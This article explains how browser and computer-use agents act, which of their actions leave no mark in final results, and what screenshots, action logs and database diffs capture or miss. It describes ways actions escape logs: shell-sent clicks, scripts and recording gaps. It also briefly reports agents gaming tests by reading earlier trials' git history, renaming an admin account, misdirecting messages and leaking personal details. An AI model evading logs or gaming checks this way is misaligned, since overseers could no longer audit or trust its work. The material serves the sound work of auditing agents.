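# Ephemeral actions of browser and computer-use agents and what session traces capture

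## How browser and computer-use agents act

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its interface by reading the screen or page and issuing clicks, keystrokes and similar actions. A browser agent does this inside a web browser. OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar as typical uses. Agents also do jobs that span several programs and would take a person an hour or more.

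A session is one run of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final answer. At the end, the user has the answer and any changes the agent made on the computer, such as a saved file or a sent message. Many of the agent's actions are ephemeral, meaning that they affect neither the answer nor those changes. A search that found nothing, or a page the agent opened and closed, is lost unless someone kept a record of the session, called a session trace. Traces differ a good deal in what they contain and how long they last.

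### One turn of the loop

An agent repeatedly looks at the screen, acts, and looks again to see the result. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, developer documentation for its Claude models, explains this loop with an example in which a user asks Claude to save a picture of a cat to the desktop. A program usually called the harness connects the model to the computer. It sends the model the instruction, a list of available tools and, once the model requests one, a screenshot of the desktop. The model replies with a sentence about opening the web browser and two requests, first for a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down, then for a new screenshot.

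The model has no direct connection to the machine, so the harness carries out the click, captures the screen, and sends the results back. The model then chooses its next action. The session ends when the model replies in text without requesting another action, or when the number of rounds reaches a limit.

Models often ask for several actions at once. In another of Anthropic's examples, the model clicks near the top of the screen, types "pictures of cats" and takes a screenshot in one reply. The harness runs the three actions in order and skips the rest if one fails. It must return an image for the screenshot, but "OK" is enough for the click and the typing. The agent therefore sees the screen only after the third action. OpenAI's integration guide also describes taking one screenshot after the whole batch. Even when the model receives an image, it may make little use of it. Anthropic warns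 that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and evaluate it.

### What the agent sees

Screenshots have the great advantage of working for any program with a window, but they show only part of the computer's state. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 87 agents, distinguishes this state from the agent's observation of it. The state includes every running process, while a screenshot may show only the program in front.

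A screenshot also shows only a single moment. Sager and colleagues point out that research on these agents commonly assumes nothing moves between actions, so the screen is usually captured only after the agent acts. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks, XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026) describe a case where this assumption fails. On a travel booking site, a promotional pop-up keeps moving while the agent decides what to do. The screenshot shows the close button, but the pop-up has moved by the time the click lands.

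A web page can also reach the agent as text. The browser represents each page as a tree of elements called the document object model (DOM), and a harness can give the agent the HTML markup for that tree. Raw markup is long and much of it concerns styling, so harnesses tend to prune it first, keeping only a few attributes of each element or only the elements that look relevant to the task.

The accessibility tree is a text outline of a page or window that applications supply for screen readers and other assistive technology. It lists each element's role, name, value and states. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documentation shows that a model reading a page receives lines such as `link "Getting started" [ref_2]` and `textbox "Search docs" [ref_3]`. On its next turn, the agent can click ref_2 without working out where the link is on the screen.

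The accessibility tree can be incomplete, though. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper on agents that mix screen, accessibility tree and code, notes that the tree may have no entry for content that a program draws itself, and may omit some items in a long list until the program renders them. Two agents on the same page at the same moment can therefore see rather different things, so a copy of one agent's observation can't replace a copy of the other's.

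### What the agent can do

The basic actions are the ones a person performs with a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's computer tool has nine of them. Anthropic's desktop version has 17, including a zoom for small text, and its browser version has 27 by default. The common ones look like this:

| Action | What the agent supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Click | a screen position or an element reference | (512, 742), or ref_2 |
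| Type | text for whichever field has the focus | pictures of cats |
| Scroll | a direction and a number of wheel clicks | down, 3 |
| Drag | a start point and an end point | (200, 300) to (600, 300) |
| Key combination | the keys to press together | ctrl+s |
| Navigate | a web address, or a move through the history | back |

Many agents can run code or shell commands (text commands to the operating system) as well as use the graphical interface. In the runs that XLANG Lab and collaborators analysed, clicks made up 27.4% of actions, followed by terminal commands at 24.7%, key combinations at 14.0% and waiting at 13.9%. The mix varies by model. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and APIs (interfaces meant for programs, not people), while Claude Opus 4.7 spent roughly 37% on these and 37% on the graphical interface.

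During 2026, computer-use agents shifted further towards acting through code. OpenAI's developer guide now recommends code execution for GPT-6 Astra and keeps the click-and-type tool as an alternative. With code execution, the model writes a script that operates the interface. One call can then contain many actions, with loops and conditions that determine which of them run.

In *OpenGCUA*, an open project from Alibaba (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model can request a screenshot, the accessibility tree, both or neither. The only thing it always receives is the output of its own program. The team's earlier agent received a screenshot after every step. With the new design, a script can open a window, read a value, act on it and close the window before the model receives anything, so there may be no screenshot of that window. Across eight models, the full design raised scores and cut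 the number of steps per task by an average of 53.0% compared with batches of clicks and keystrokes.

### Trajectories, traces and grades

The trajectory is the ordered sequence of what the agent observed and did in a session. To write it down, let $s_0$ be the state of the computer at the start, $a_1$ the first action and $s_1$ the state that follows it. After $T$ actions the trajectory is

$$s_0, a_1, s_1, a_2, s_2, \ldots, a_T, s_T$$

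and the agent gives its final answer, $y$. The agent never has $s_t$ itself, only an observation $o_t$ of it, such as a screenshot. Some authors therefore write the observations into the sequence as well, as do Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 95 failed agent runs. Sager and colleagues drop the states and keep only observations and actions. The choice has a practical side: if something changed in $s_t$ and did not show in $o_t$, then a perfect copy of everything the agent saw would still miss it.

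A session trace is the stored part of a trajectory. It may be a folder of screenshots, a list of commands or a recording of changes to the page, and each omits different information from the trajectory.

Outcome grading scores a session only by $y$ or $s_T$. The graders in *OSWORLD 2.0* mostly work this way, checking the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task, in no required order, since a task may have several valid solutions. *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer benchmark of 300 tasks on desktops, phones and the web, also grades the final state. This catches many mistakes. For example, when an agent in one OS-Omni task submits the same bank transfer twice, the mistake shows up in the final state because the second transfer is a durable effect, a change that outlasts the session.

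A trajectory audit scores a session by examining the trace of how the agent reached the result. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), human annotators divided each task into an average of 9.2 subgoals and marked which subgoal each step served and whether the step advanced it. They judged that 59.8% of steps did advance their subgoal.

Wang, Wen and colleagues define the difference precisely. Let $G$ be the condition that the finished task must satisfy, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions the agent may take. Completing the task requires only that $G(s_T)$ holds. Completing it within the rules also requires that $a_t \in \mathcal{A}$ for every $t$ from 1 to $T$, and that nothing breaks the conditions the task was supposed to preserve. A grader can check the first requirement by looking at $s_T$, but can't check the second from $s_T$ alone unless every forbidden action leaves evidence there.

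### How long sessions run

The larger $T$ is, the more happens between the start and the end. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls (requests from the model to the harness) per task in OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, compared with about 30 in the first OSWorld. A person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for one of the new tasks, while the old ones took roughly two minutes.

The figure of 318 comes from runs where the model could make only one call per step. When the testers allowed batches, the same model made 597 calls in 161 steps, nearly twice as many calls in about half as many steps. GPT-5.5, which always batches, made 150 calls in 95 steps. A step count therefore means little unless the reader knows how many calls each step can include.

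The same caveat applies to newer counts. *StateAct* (2026), a July system that checks a program's data before its screen, averages about 155 model turns per OSWorld 2.0 task, including 98 by the main agent's helper agents. Sessions in *OSWorld-Pro*, from September, average 55 steps, and the longest has 149. *AgentHorizon* (2026), an October benchmark for programs that judge computer-use sessions, has a median session length of 121 steps and a maximum of 358. Sessions are also getting faster. In OpenAI's latency simulations, GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes to complete an OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

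A single step may be a whole script, so the lower step counts don't mean that agents now do less. A run can also contain many steps and change very little. In one run that Wang and colleagues at Villanova University examine, an agent in a simulated software company has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged in to the company chat as an administrator, the agent renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else and waits. For the remaining 81 turns it reports that it is still waiting. The run lasts 22 minutes and contains 98 actions by the agent, but the only changes it makes outside the agent are the renamed account and the misdirected message.

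A grader that checks for the repository and the server finds neither and correctly marks the run as a failure. It has no reason to check the user directory, where the administrator's account still has the wrong name. The end state alone also can't show whether the agent spent 81 turns waiting or doing something else that left no mark. How much can someone learn about the intermediate steps by inspecting only $y$ or $s_T$?

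## Why most actions leave nothing in the final result

The final result usually retains very little of what the agent did, and a better grader can't recover the rest if it has only the final state $s_T$ and the answer $y$. Any such grader computes a function $g(s_T, y)$, so it gives the same grade to two sessions that end in the same state with the same answer, however differently the agent behaved along the way.

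Many different sessions end in the same final state and answer. Adding a detour in which the agent opens a help page, reads it and goes back doesn't change either one, even if the agent repeats the detour fifty times. An unlimited number of sessions can therefore lead to the same state and answer, so nobody can reconstruct a session from these two alone, without some other record.

In principle, $s_T$ covers the whole computer, and the detour to the help page may well have left something there, such as an entry in the browser's history. Graders check much less. According to Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the scripts for the OSWorld benchmark inspect things like files, application settings, database contents and interface elements. If no check covers the browser's history, the detour doesn't affect the grade, even if a record of it remains on the disk.

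### Where actions leave marks

An action can leave evidence in the result, in the user's browser or machine, or on the websites' servers. Users can't read the records on those servers, and their own machine holds evidence only if the browser ran there. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested seven browsing agents. Five run on the user's computer and two, ChatGPT Agent and Manus, run in the cloud. A cloud agent's browsing history and cookies (small pieces of data that sites store in a browser) accumulate on the provider's machine.

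| Ephemeral action | In the result | In the user's browser or machine | On websites' servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click or scroll | nothing | a history entry if a new page opened | a page request if one followed; the click or scroll itself if the site runs tracking scripts |
| Form entry that the agent deletes or abandons | nothing | perhaps a saved draft | nothing, or the text itself if a script sent it |
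| Search | nothing, unless the agent used what it found | usually a history entry | the query |
| Shortcut | the same result as doing the task properly | a history entry, or nothing | a request, if the shortcut went through a website |

Most clicks and scrolls only change what the screen shows. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a study of what agents reveal while shopping, treats the website as an observer. The site can log page requests on its server, and scripts running in the page can also record clicks and scrolling. Wang and colleagues built a site with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum, and recorded typing, scrolling and mouse movements over 1,000 trials per agent. All seven agents completed the tasks, so success doesn't distinguish them. But a classifier using only the behavioural data identified the agent almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that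 combines precision and recall) of 0.999. Manus, for example, tends to jump straight to an element, while Claude scrolls in short bursts.

Text that an agent types and then deletes is missing from the finished form. Skyvern, an open-source agent in the same experiment, repeatedly typed an entry and deleted all of it, possibly because it was trying several versions from its model before settling on one. But the page may have sent a copy elsewhere before the agent deletes the text. In *Every Keystroke You Make*, Munir, Demir and colleagues (2025) crawled a sample of 15,000 websites and found that third parties collected form inputs on 14.5% of them without anyone submitting the form.

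The same researchers typed a different email address into each site's forms and never pressed submit. They later received unsolicited marketing mail that they could trace to 50 of the sites. They caught a script intercepting keystrokes on only three of these, so it is unclear how the other addresses reached marketers. *Tracker Installations Are Not Created Equal* (2025) explains that advertisers want an address because it links a visit to an identity that the tracking company already holds.

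Agents often enter text differently from people. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet paste their text, and Claude normally fills a field in one go. A script that listens only for key presses would presumably miss this text, but one that reads the field's contents would still get it. Most of the collection behind the 14.5% figure worked by reading the page directly.

When an agent runs a search, the search engine receives the query, but the final result reflects the search only if the agent used what it found. A fruitless search therefore looks the same as no search. For example, if a user asks whether a particular child's car seat is safe to buy, an agent that looked for recalls and found none may give the same answer as one that never looked, though only the agent that looked has a reason for its answer.

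Shortcuts are ways of reaching the graded result without doing the task as asked. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a report on Microsoft's family of browser agents, describes a rule that forbids the model producing the training examples from building complex web addresses to bypass a site's interface. An agent that did so could end on the same page as one that clicked through the menus, and only the history and the site's logs would show the difference.

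Other shortcuts leave less evidence. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the git history (the record of changes to the code) from earlier trials. Reading that history doesn't alter it, so the finished work doesn't show where the ideas came from. An agent that answers from memory, without opening the site it was supposed to consult, leaves no evidence in any of the three places.

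Some products keep more than the final result. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes how browsers with a built-in agent, such as Comet and Atlas, maintain an interaction history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses. They keep this history to give the model context for its next step, but it is already a session trace, which ordinary browsing wouldn't produce.

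### A hotel search in twelve steps

In this invented example, a user asks an agent to report the cheapest refundable hotel room for two nights, and the agent takes twelve steps. The table shows which steps are visible on the last page the agent had open and which can reach the hotel site's server.

| Step | Visible on the last page? | Can reach the hotel site's server? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the web for hotels | no | no, the query goes to the search engine |
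| 2. Open a hotel site | yes | yes |
| 3. Type the dates | yes | yes |
| 4. Tick "refundable" | no | yes, if the site then fetches a new list |
| 5. Open a member-price pop-up | no | only through a tracking script |
| 6. Type the user's email address | no | possibly, even without a submit button |
| 7. See a lower price, $162 | no | possibly, if the server supplied the price |
| 8. Close the pop-up | no | only through a tracking script |
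| 9. Untick "refundable" | only as an empty box | yes, if the site then fetches a new list |
| 10. Sort by price | yes | yes, if the server does the sorting |
| 11. Read the top price, $180 | the price, but not the reading | no |
| 12. Answer the user | no | no |

The agent answers that the cheapest refundable room costs $180 for the two nights. This is correct, because the cheapest room at the public price happens to be refundable that day, but the agent had no good grounds for saying so. While the box was ticked, the $180 room was further down the list, off the screen. After step 9, the list included every room but didn't show refund terms. Those are on each room's own page, and the agent never opened any of these pages.

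Someone who reads only the answer learns the price but sees no sign of the member price or the email address. If they book the room, they will find that it is refundable, as promised.

The last page is more informative, because a careful reader would notice the empty box and realise that a list of all rooms doesn't support the word "refundable". But they couldn't tell whether the agent had ever ticked the box, and they would see no sign of the pop-up.

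The hotel site's operator could reconstruct most of the visit, including the filter going on and off and perhaps the address. But it has no access to the user's request or the agent's reasoning, an assumption Roh and colleagues make about any website in this position. Shoppers often untick filters, so without knowing that this user wanted a refundable room, the operator has no reason to think anything went wrong. It also never learns what the agent reported.

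In a more careful session, the agent would keep the box ticked, ignore the pop-up, sort by price, open the page for the $180 room to confirm its terms, and give the same answer. A grader that compares the answer with the correct price would pass both sessions.

Typing the address is an ephemeral action, but if the site stored the address, the user may get the hotel's marketing mail for years.

### Comparing the database before and after

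A thorough way to check an end state is to compare the whole database before and after the session, row by row. Awadallah and colleagues do this for Fara-1.5, released in June 2026. They built six imitation web services, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, and they control the full back end of each. When a task should change something, they copy the database before the agent starts and again after it finishes. A tool called sqldiff lists the rows that differ, and a language model judges whether the list contains the change the task called for and nothing else.

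Let $R(s)$ be the set of rows in the database when the computer is in state $s$. The comparison produces two lists:

$$\text{new or altered rows} = R(s_T) \setminus R(s_0), \qquad \text{deleted or overwritten rows} = R(s_0) \setminus R(s_T)$$

If an agent accepts a meeting and accidentally deletes another, the deletion appears in the second list even if no one thought to check for it. The method would also have detected that an agent in the simulated software company renamed the administrator account to "Alex Turner".

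Several other benchmarks from 2026 use versions of this check. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), which covers business software tasks, an agent fails if it makes any insertion, deletion or update that the task didn't require, whatever else it got right. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the checking program first discards columns that change by themselves, such as timestamps, then matches rows by their unique keys, and treats a change as unauthorised unless the task's author declared it.

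Comparing rows is hard to improve on for detecting unrequested writes, but it misses anything that leaves the rows unchanged. Reading is the most important case. An agent that opens every message in a mailbox may change no rows. Some applications store the time when someone last viewed a record, but a comparison that discards timestamps would miss this evidence. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), a November study of the damage agents cause, included a plan to measure how often protected rows leaked into the agent's output, which would leave the database unchanged. The scoring program never implemented the measure, and the study reports no figure.

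Text that the agent types and then deletes usually exists only in the browser and never reaches the database. If an agent writes a row and later removes it, both lists are empty. They are also empty when the software rejects a change. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the platform refused 31% of the changes that a command-line agent attempted, compared with 2% for an agent that used ready-made tools. The researchers could count these attempts only because they had the requests from each session.

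The comparison also covers only the database. If an agent on the imitation marketplace could look something up on an outside site, testers could not check that site's records. On the live web, testers rarely have access to anything behind the page. For live websites, Awadallah and colleagues instead use a language model that scores the trajectory step by step. The database check applies only to sessions in the imitation services, which make up 12.8% of Fara-1.5's training data, compared with 60.0% for sessions on the live web.

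For read-only tasks, such as finding a date in a mailbox, the grader compares the agent's final answer with one prepared in advance. The hotel task would pass because the agent's answer and the prepared answer would both be $180. If the site had saved the email address as a new member record, a row-by-row comparison would reveal it, but read-only tasks aren't scored that way.

Awadallah and colleagues evaluate more than correctness. They report that agents often complete tasks with redundant clicks, unnecessary page visits and repeated checks. A separate judge rates each session's efficiency from 1 to 5, and they keep only sessions that score at least 4. Another judge checks whether the agent consulted the user before irreversible actions. Both judges need the trajectory to make these assessments. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of 507 business tasks that accepts any sequence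 of reads and writes, also adds checks to its database comparison for requirements that can't be verified from the database.

### Why running the task again doesn't help

If nobody kept a record of a session, running the task again may not show what the agent did, because the new session can go quite differently. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks but all ten times on only about 36%, so the outcome varied between runs on roughly four tasks in ten. Runs with the same outcome may also have taken different steps.

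Part of the variation comes from the model. Language models normally choose each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely option. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested three smaller models at temperature 0, using software meant to remove other numerical variation, and the models still didn't succeed consistently. One, a Qwen model, succeeded in 29.3% of its attempts but solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three attempts. Making it follow the same written plan every time raised these figures only to 31.3% and 21.9%.

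Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 coding-agent sessions for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that runs of the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text, even at temperature 0. Rounding and the way servers batch requests are enough to change a word. The agent then reads its changed output at the next step, and the small difference can lead to a different strategy. Coding agents work mostly with text, but computer-use agents feed their earlier output back to the model in much the same way.

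Runs that start from the same state can also differ widely. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in real business software, resets the software before each run. On one task, the same model scored 0 in one run and 0.679 in another.

On live websites, the starting point also changes. Prices move, rooms sell out and pop-ups come and go. Even changes unrelated to the task can affect the outcome. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, also lists slow pages, timeouts and server errors as causes.

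Average scores can hide all this, because an average can stay steady while different tasks succeed each time. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark on live websites, repeated its tests three times at temperature 0, and the standard deviation of the success rates was at most 1.4 percentage points. It attributes the variation mainly to changes on the websites, although the results from Bjarnason and colleagues suggest that the models contributed too.

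Reruns show how often an agent tends to do something. If it typed the email address in three of ten repeats of the hotel task, the user would have good reason to suspect that it did so originally, but they still wouldn't know. The reruns would also have given the address to the site, possibly for the first time.

A count of actions also leaves out their order, which can matter. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes agents that repeat the same types of action from agents that repeat them in the same order. In the hotel task, an agent that reads the top price before unticking "refundable" has a reason to call the room refundable, but an agent that takes the same actions in the reverse order does not.

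### When the result is enough

A user who got what they wanted may have little reason to care about the lost actions, most of which are things like scrolling too far or opening the wrong menu. Anthropic recommends that testers often "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took", because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated and would lose marks on a test that requires a fixed sequence of steps.

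Some evidence suggests that the harmless actions predominate. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* counted how often agents changed records during tasks that required only finding information, so any change was unrequested. The command-line agent made such changes on 9 of 465 tasks and the tool-using agent on 2 of 466. But each task involved only one platform, and the researchers expect side effects to matter more on harder tasks. The count also leaves out anything the agents read or disclosed.

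Checking only the result works well if the user can do so easily and the steps affect nobody. Suppose an agent renames 200 files in a folder on a computer with no internet connection. The user can look through the folder and compare it with a backup. If the agent opened the wrong menu a dozen times, it wasted only a little time.

The hotel task meets neither condition. The user would have to repeat much of the search to confirm that $180 is the lowest refundable price. Many requests for information have this problem, because people delegate them to avoid searching themselves. Typing the address may also have affected the user, however good the answer was.

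Disclosures of this kind can be frequent. Roh and colleagues gave agents shopping tasks mixed with personal details that the tasks didn't require, such as a recent divorce, and ran them 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay. In one setting on Amazon, with OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, the agents directly disclosed such details 905 times through clicks and navigation and 182 times through typed text. Clicking a filter can reveal as much as typing a search query. The balance varies by site, however. On eBay, with the same model and software, the agents made 28 disclosures through clicks and navigation and 58 through text. Some disclosures were also less serious than others, since the irrelevant details included mild ones such as a preference for Bluetooth. A user who received a sensible product recommendation could not tell from it what the shop had learned.

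Anthropic's advice is also narrower than the objection, since it is aimed at tests that prescribe a path. The same guide tells developers to read the transcripts of many trials, and Anthropic doesn't trust a score until someone has read some of them. One reason is that a grader may have rejected a valid solution. Another is that a correct result may have been lucky, which makes it poor evidence about the next request. The same twelve steps would give the hotel user a wrong answer on a day when the cheapest room is non-refundable, and the user couldn't have foreseen this from the first answer.

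## What screenshots and action logs keep

Since a rerun can't recover a lost session, someone has to record it while it happens. The two most common records are screenshots and action logs. An action log lists the commands the agent issued, such as clicks, typing and scrolling, with their arguments and times. A reader usually needs both records, because neither one alone shows an action together with the screen it led to.

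### Screenshot timing

A harness may save an image after every action, once per model turn, or only when the model requests one. The *Tracing API* documentation from Cua, which makes software for computer-use agents, describes a recorder that saves an image after each click, key press or piece of typing. OpenAI's loop captures the screen once per batch of actions, while Anthropic's tool does so only when the model requests it. If an agent clicks a search box, types a query and presses Enter in one batch, Cua's recorder would produce three images and OpenAI's loop would produce one. Anthropic's tool would produce none unless the model or the developer adds a screenshot.

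When the model acts by writing code, its script determines when to capture the screen. OpenAI's sample instructions tell the model to look at the screen after a short group of actions and to keep the screenshots in memory. These screenshots are never saved as files on the agent's machine, so the only copies are the ones the script sends back to the model, and those last only if the harness saves them.

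A half-second delay can change what a screenshot shows. Anthropic's sample code waits that long after a click because some applications are slow to respond. A screenshot taken sooner may still show the old page, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the click did nothing.

Harnesses also shrink and discard images. Models accept images only up to a certain size, so harnesses have to scale down large screens, and fine print may be illegible if the trace holds only the smaller copy. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units that measure a model's input). When developers have to remove old screenshots from the conversation, Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and pruning every 25 turns. If the harness then saves only the final conversation as its trace, most of the images are lost. Anthropic advises against such pruning with its newest models because it invalidates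 some of the model's earlier thinking.

A screenshot is good evidence of what the screen displayed at one moment. It doesn't include the part of the page below the visible area, or a message that appeared and vanished between two captures. It also can't establish that the software saved anything, because a form may display a new address that never reached the database. A "Saved" notice is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the save succeeded.

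### What a log entry contains

OpenAI's guide gives this example of a click followed by typed text:

```
{ "type": "click", "button": "left", "x": 405, "y": 157 }
{ "type": "type", "text": "penguin" }
```

The numbers give a position in pixels from the left and top edges of the screenshot. What was there depends on the page, the window size and how far the agent had scrolled. In OpenAI's example it was a search field, but on another page the same entry could record a click on "Delete account".

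The second entry doesn't name a field. Typed text goes to whichever field has the keyboard focus, normally the last one the agent clicked. A reader has to work out the field from earlier entries, which sometimes don't identify it. Anthropic's click action can omit the coordinates, and the click then happens wherever the pointer already is. If the agent reached the field by pressing Tab four times, a reader would need to know the order of the fields on the page.

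To find out what the agent clicked, the reader needs the screenshot from just before the click, at the right scale. Anthropic's sample code shrinks a display of 1512 by 982 pixels to about 88% of its width and height, and the model gives coordinates for the smaller image. On that display, the click at (512, 742) in the cat example would be at about (582, 843). Someone who plots the unscaled coordinates on the full-size screenshot will mark the wrong spot, possibly on a different button.

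Even an accurately logged click location may not be where the agent meant to click. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) classifies the failures of agents that operate graphical interfaces, including cases where the model intends the correct target but the coordinates miss it. The log entry for a near miss looks the same as the entry for a deliberate click on empty space.

Browser agents can avoid some of this by naming an element. With Anthropic's browser tool, an entry may record a click on `ref_3` instead of a position. The trace has to include the reading of the page that assigned this label, because the label is meaningless without it. The label is valid only until the page navigates or changes materially. To enter text, an agent can use `form_input`, which sets the value of a named field, or `type`, which sends the text to the current focus. Two agents that fill in the same form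 can therefore leave logs that differ in how clearly they identify the fields.

### Steel's first logger and its replacement

*Why we built Agent Traces* (Wilson and Ryu, 2026) describes the first logger built by Steel, which runs browsers for other companies' agents. The logger collected events from the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the interface through which other programs monitor and control the browser. It recorded a click as a pair of coordinates and typing as one row per key, with nothing to connect the keys to a field. The engineers wanted to turn recorded sessions into instructions that another agent could follow, but the recordings worked only on the same page at the same window size.

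The first remedy was to query the browser after each click for the element at those coordinates. This worked but was too slow. Under heavy use the timeline drifted, and the logger could miss the second of two events in quick succession.

They then moved the recorder into the page. A script there records each interaction as it happens, including the element, the name a person would use for it, its position and several ways of finding it again. The new log can record a click on the "Sign in" button, where the old one had only the click's coordinates. The script has to keep working through navigation and inside frames (pages embedded in other pages), and some websites resist scripts they don't recognise, so Steel's *Agent Traces API* provides details of the target only "when available".

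Steel also condenses the events for display. If an agent types "apple" into the email field, Steel stores five events but shows one timeline row for five characters of input. It shows gaps of more than ten seconds as idle time, and two clicks on the same element within half a second as a double-click.

These rules make a long session readable, but they can hide the ephemeral actions that a reviewer most wants to see. If a script ticks a box and immediately unticks it, this would appear as a double-click. A row that summarises a burst of typing may not show text that the agent entered and then deleted. Steel applies the rules only after recording and keeps the raw events, so a reviewer who suspects something can check them.

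### Cua's two recorders

What a trace contains depends on where the recorder is placed. Cua's tracing interface, for example, records the calls that control the computer. The sample entry lists the method `left_click`, its coordinates, the time in seconds since recording began, any error, and the name of the image captured afterwards. The recorder can also store the accessibility tree, but this is off by default. It keeps typed text in full, including passwords, but only the length of the clipboard contents.

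Cua's trajectories record the agent's loop instead. *Demonstrations, skills, and trajectories* lists their contents as messages, model outputs, calls to the computer, the results of those calls, and screenshots. Each turn has its own folder. Trajectories are useful for finding out why the agent did something, because they include what the model received and wrote. The tracing record is better for working out what happened within a turn, since it has an image and a time for each action. Developers can run both at once.

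Cua no longer maintains the two packages that contain these recorders, but existing copies still work. One of the replacements, Cua Driver, is a program that lets other companies' agents operate a desktop, and it has its own recorder.

| | Tracing | Trajectories | Cua Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | calls to the computer interface | the agent's loop | action calls to the driver |
| Screenshots | after each action | once per turn | after each action, target window only |
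| Accessibility tree | optional | no | yes, except on Linux |
| Model's reasoning | no | yes | no |
| Works with other agents | yes | no | yes |

For each click, Cua Driver also saves an image with a red dot at the click point, so the reader doesn't have to convert coordinates. But it doesn't record calls that only read, such as a request for the contents of a window. That omission matters because an agent can click an element by number, and the numbers come from those calls. The saved accessibility tree may help, but Cua warns that clicks by element number don't replay reliably in a later session.

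Browser Use, an open-source library for browser agents, stores its records of a session in one object. Its *Output Format* documentation describes separate lists of the addresses visited, screenshots, actions with their parameters, errors, the model's thoughts and the content that the agent extracted from pages. The list of extracted content is useful because reading is rarely recorded anywhere else. The log includes any text the agent extracted with a command, but if the agent only looked at a screenshot, the log contains the image without indicating which part the agent used.

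### Requests and effects

An action log records each action the agent requested, $a_t$. It doesn't record the states before and after the action, $s_{t-1}$ and $s_t$, so it doesn't show what the action changed. A request can fail to produce its intended effect at several points.

The harness may never run an action the model requests. OpenAI marks a computer call "completed" when the model finishes writing it, before anything happens on the computer. When a failed action halts a batch, Anthropic tells developers to answer each skipped request with a message that it was not executed. A log that keeps the requests but not these messages will list clicks that never happened.

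The harness may also run something slightly different from the logged action. Anthropic's action for pressing a key accepts a repeat count, and its migration guide warns that older harnesses may ignore the count and press the key once. The log would then show, for example, four presses of Tab when the computer received one, and any text that followed would go into the wrong field. Clicks also land to one side of the recorded target if the harness doesn't convert coordinates for a scaled screenshot.

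An action may run without error and still do nothing useful. The sample entry in Cua's tracing documentation includes the field `"success": true`, which appears to mean only that the call raised no error. A click on a blank part of the page would presumably be logged the same way.

Sometimes even the harness can't determine whether an action took effect. In *Hybrid Computer Use*, one possible result of an action is `effect_unknown`, meaning that the input may or may not have reached the program. The instructions tell the agent to inspect the state before trying again, so that it doesn't perform the same action twice. Few formats record this uncertainty, though an "unknown" is much more useful to a reviewer than a "success" recorded by default.

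Adding screenshots lets the reader compare the screen before and after an action, but the comparison isn't conclusive. According to the instructions in *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) for a model that checks an agent's last action, a correct click occasionally changes nothing visible, as when the agent chooses a colour before drawing a line. A page can also change by itself just after a click that missed, making the click look successful.

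The agent's own verdict on whether it succeeded adds little. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* lists assuming that a failed action succeeded as a common planning error. Browser Use says the `is_successful` field in its log reports the agent's own assessment, and advises checking a purchase or submitted form with the system that was supposed to receive it.

### Actions that bypass the log

A recorder attached to one interface misses whatever the agent does through another. A shell command, for example, can move the mouse:

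```
xdotool mousemove 512 742 click 1
```

A click sent through the shell has the same effect on the screen as a request to the click tool, but a log of the click tool would have no entry for it. This practice isn't rare. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 521 mouse and keyboard operations that GPT-5.5 sent through the shell although it had a dedicated tool. A reviewer who counted only the tool's entries would think the agent had used the screen much less than it did.

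Even a complete log may not show what an agent did when it ran code. One entry may be a script that closes a pop-up if one is open, then clicks each result until one is refundable. The log keeps the script, but the number of clicks depended on what the page contained at the time. The reader can tell which actions were possible, but not which occurred, unless the script printed its progress or another recorder was running.

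Recording in the page, as Steel does, solves part of this. A click in the browser normally triggers an event in the page no matter which program sent it, so the recorder can log it. Steel's *Agent Traces* presents the log's independence from the agent's own account as a main advantage of the design. But the recorder can't log actions in other applications, or requests that a script sends to a website without opening the page.

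Recordings can also have gaps in time. Cua's tracing starts and stops on command. Cua Driver keeps its recording status in memory, so restarting the program resets it, and later actions go unrecorded until someone turns recording on again. An empty stretch in a log may mean the agent was idle or recording was off.

### The agent's written reasoning

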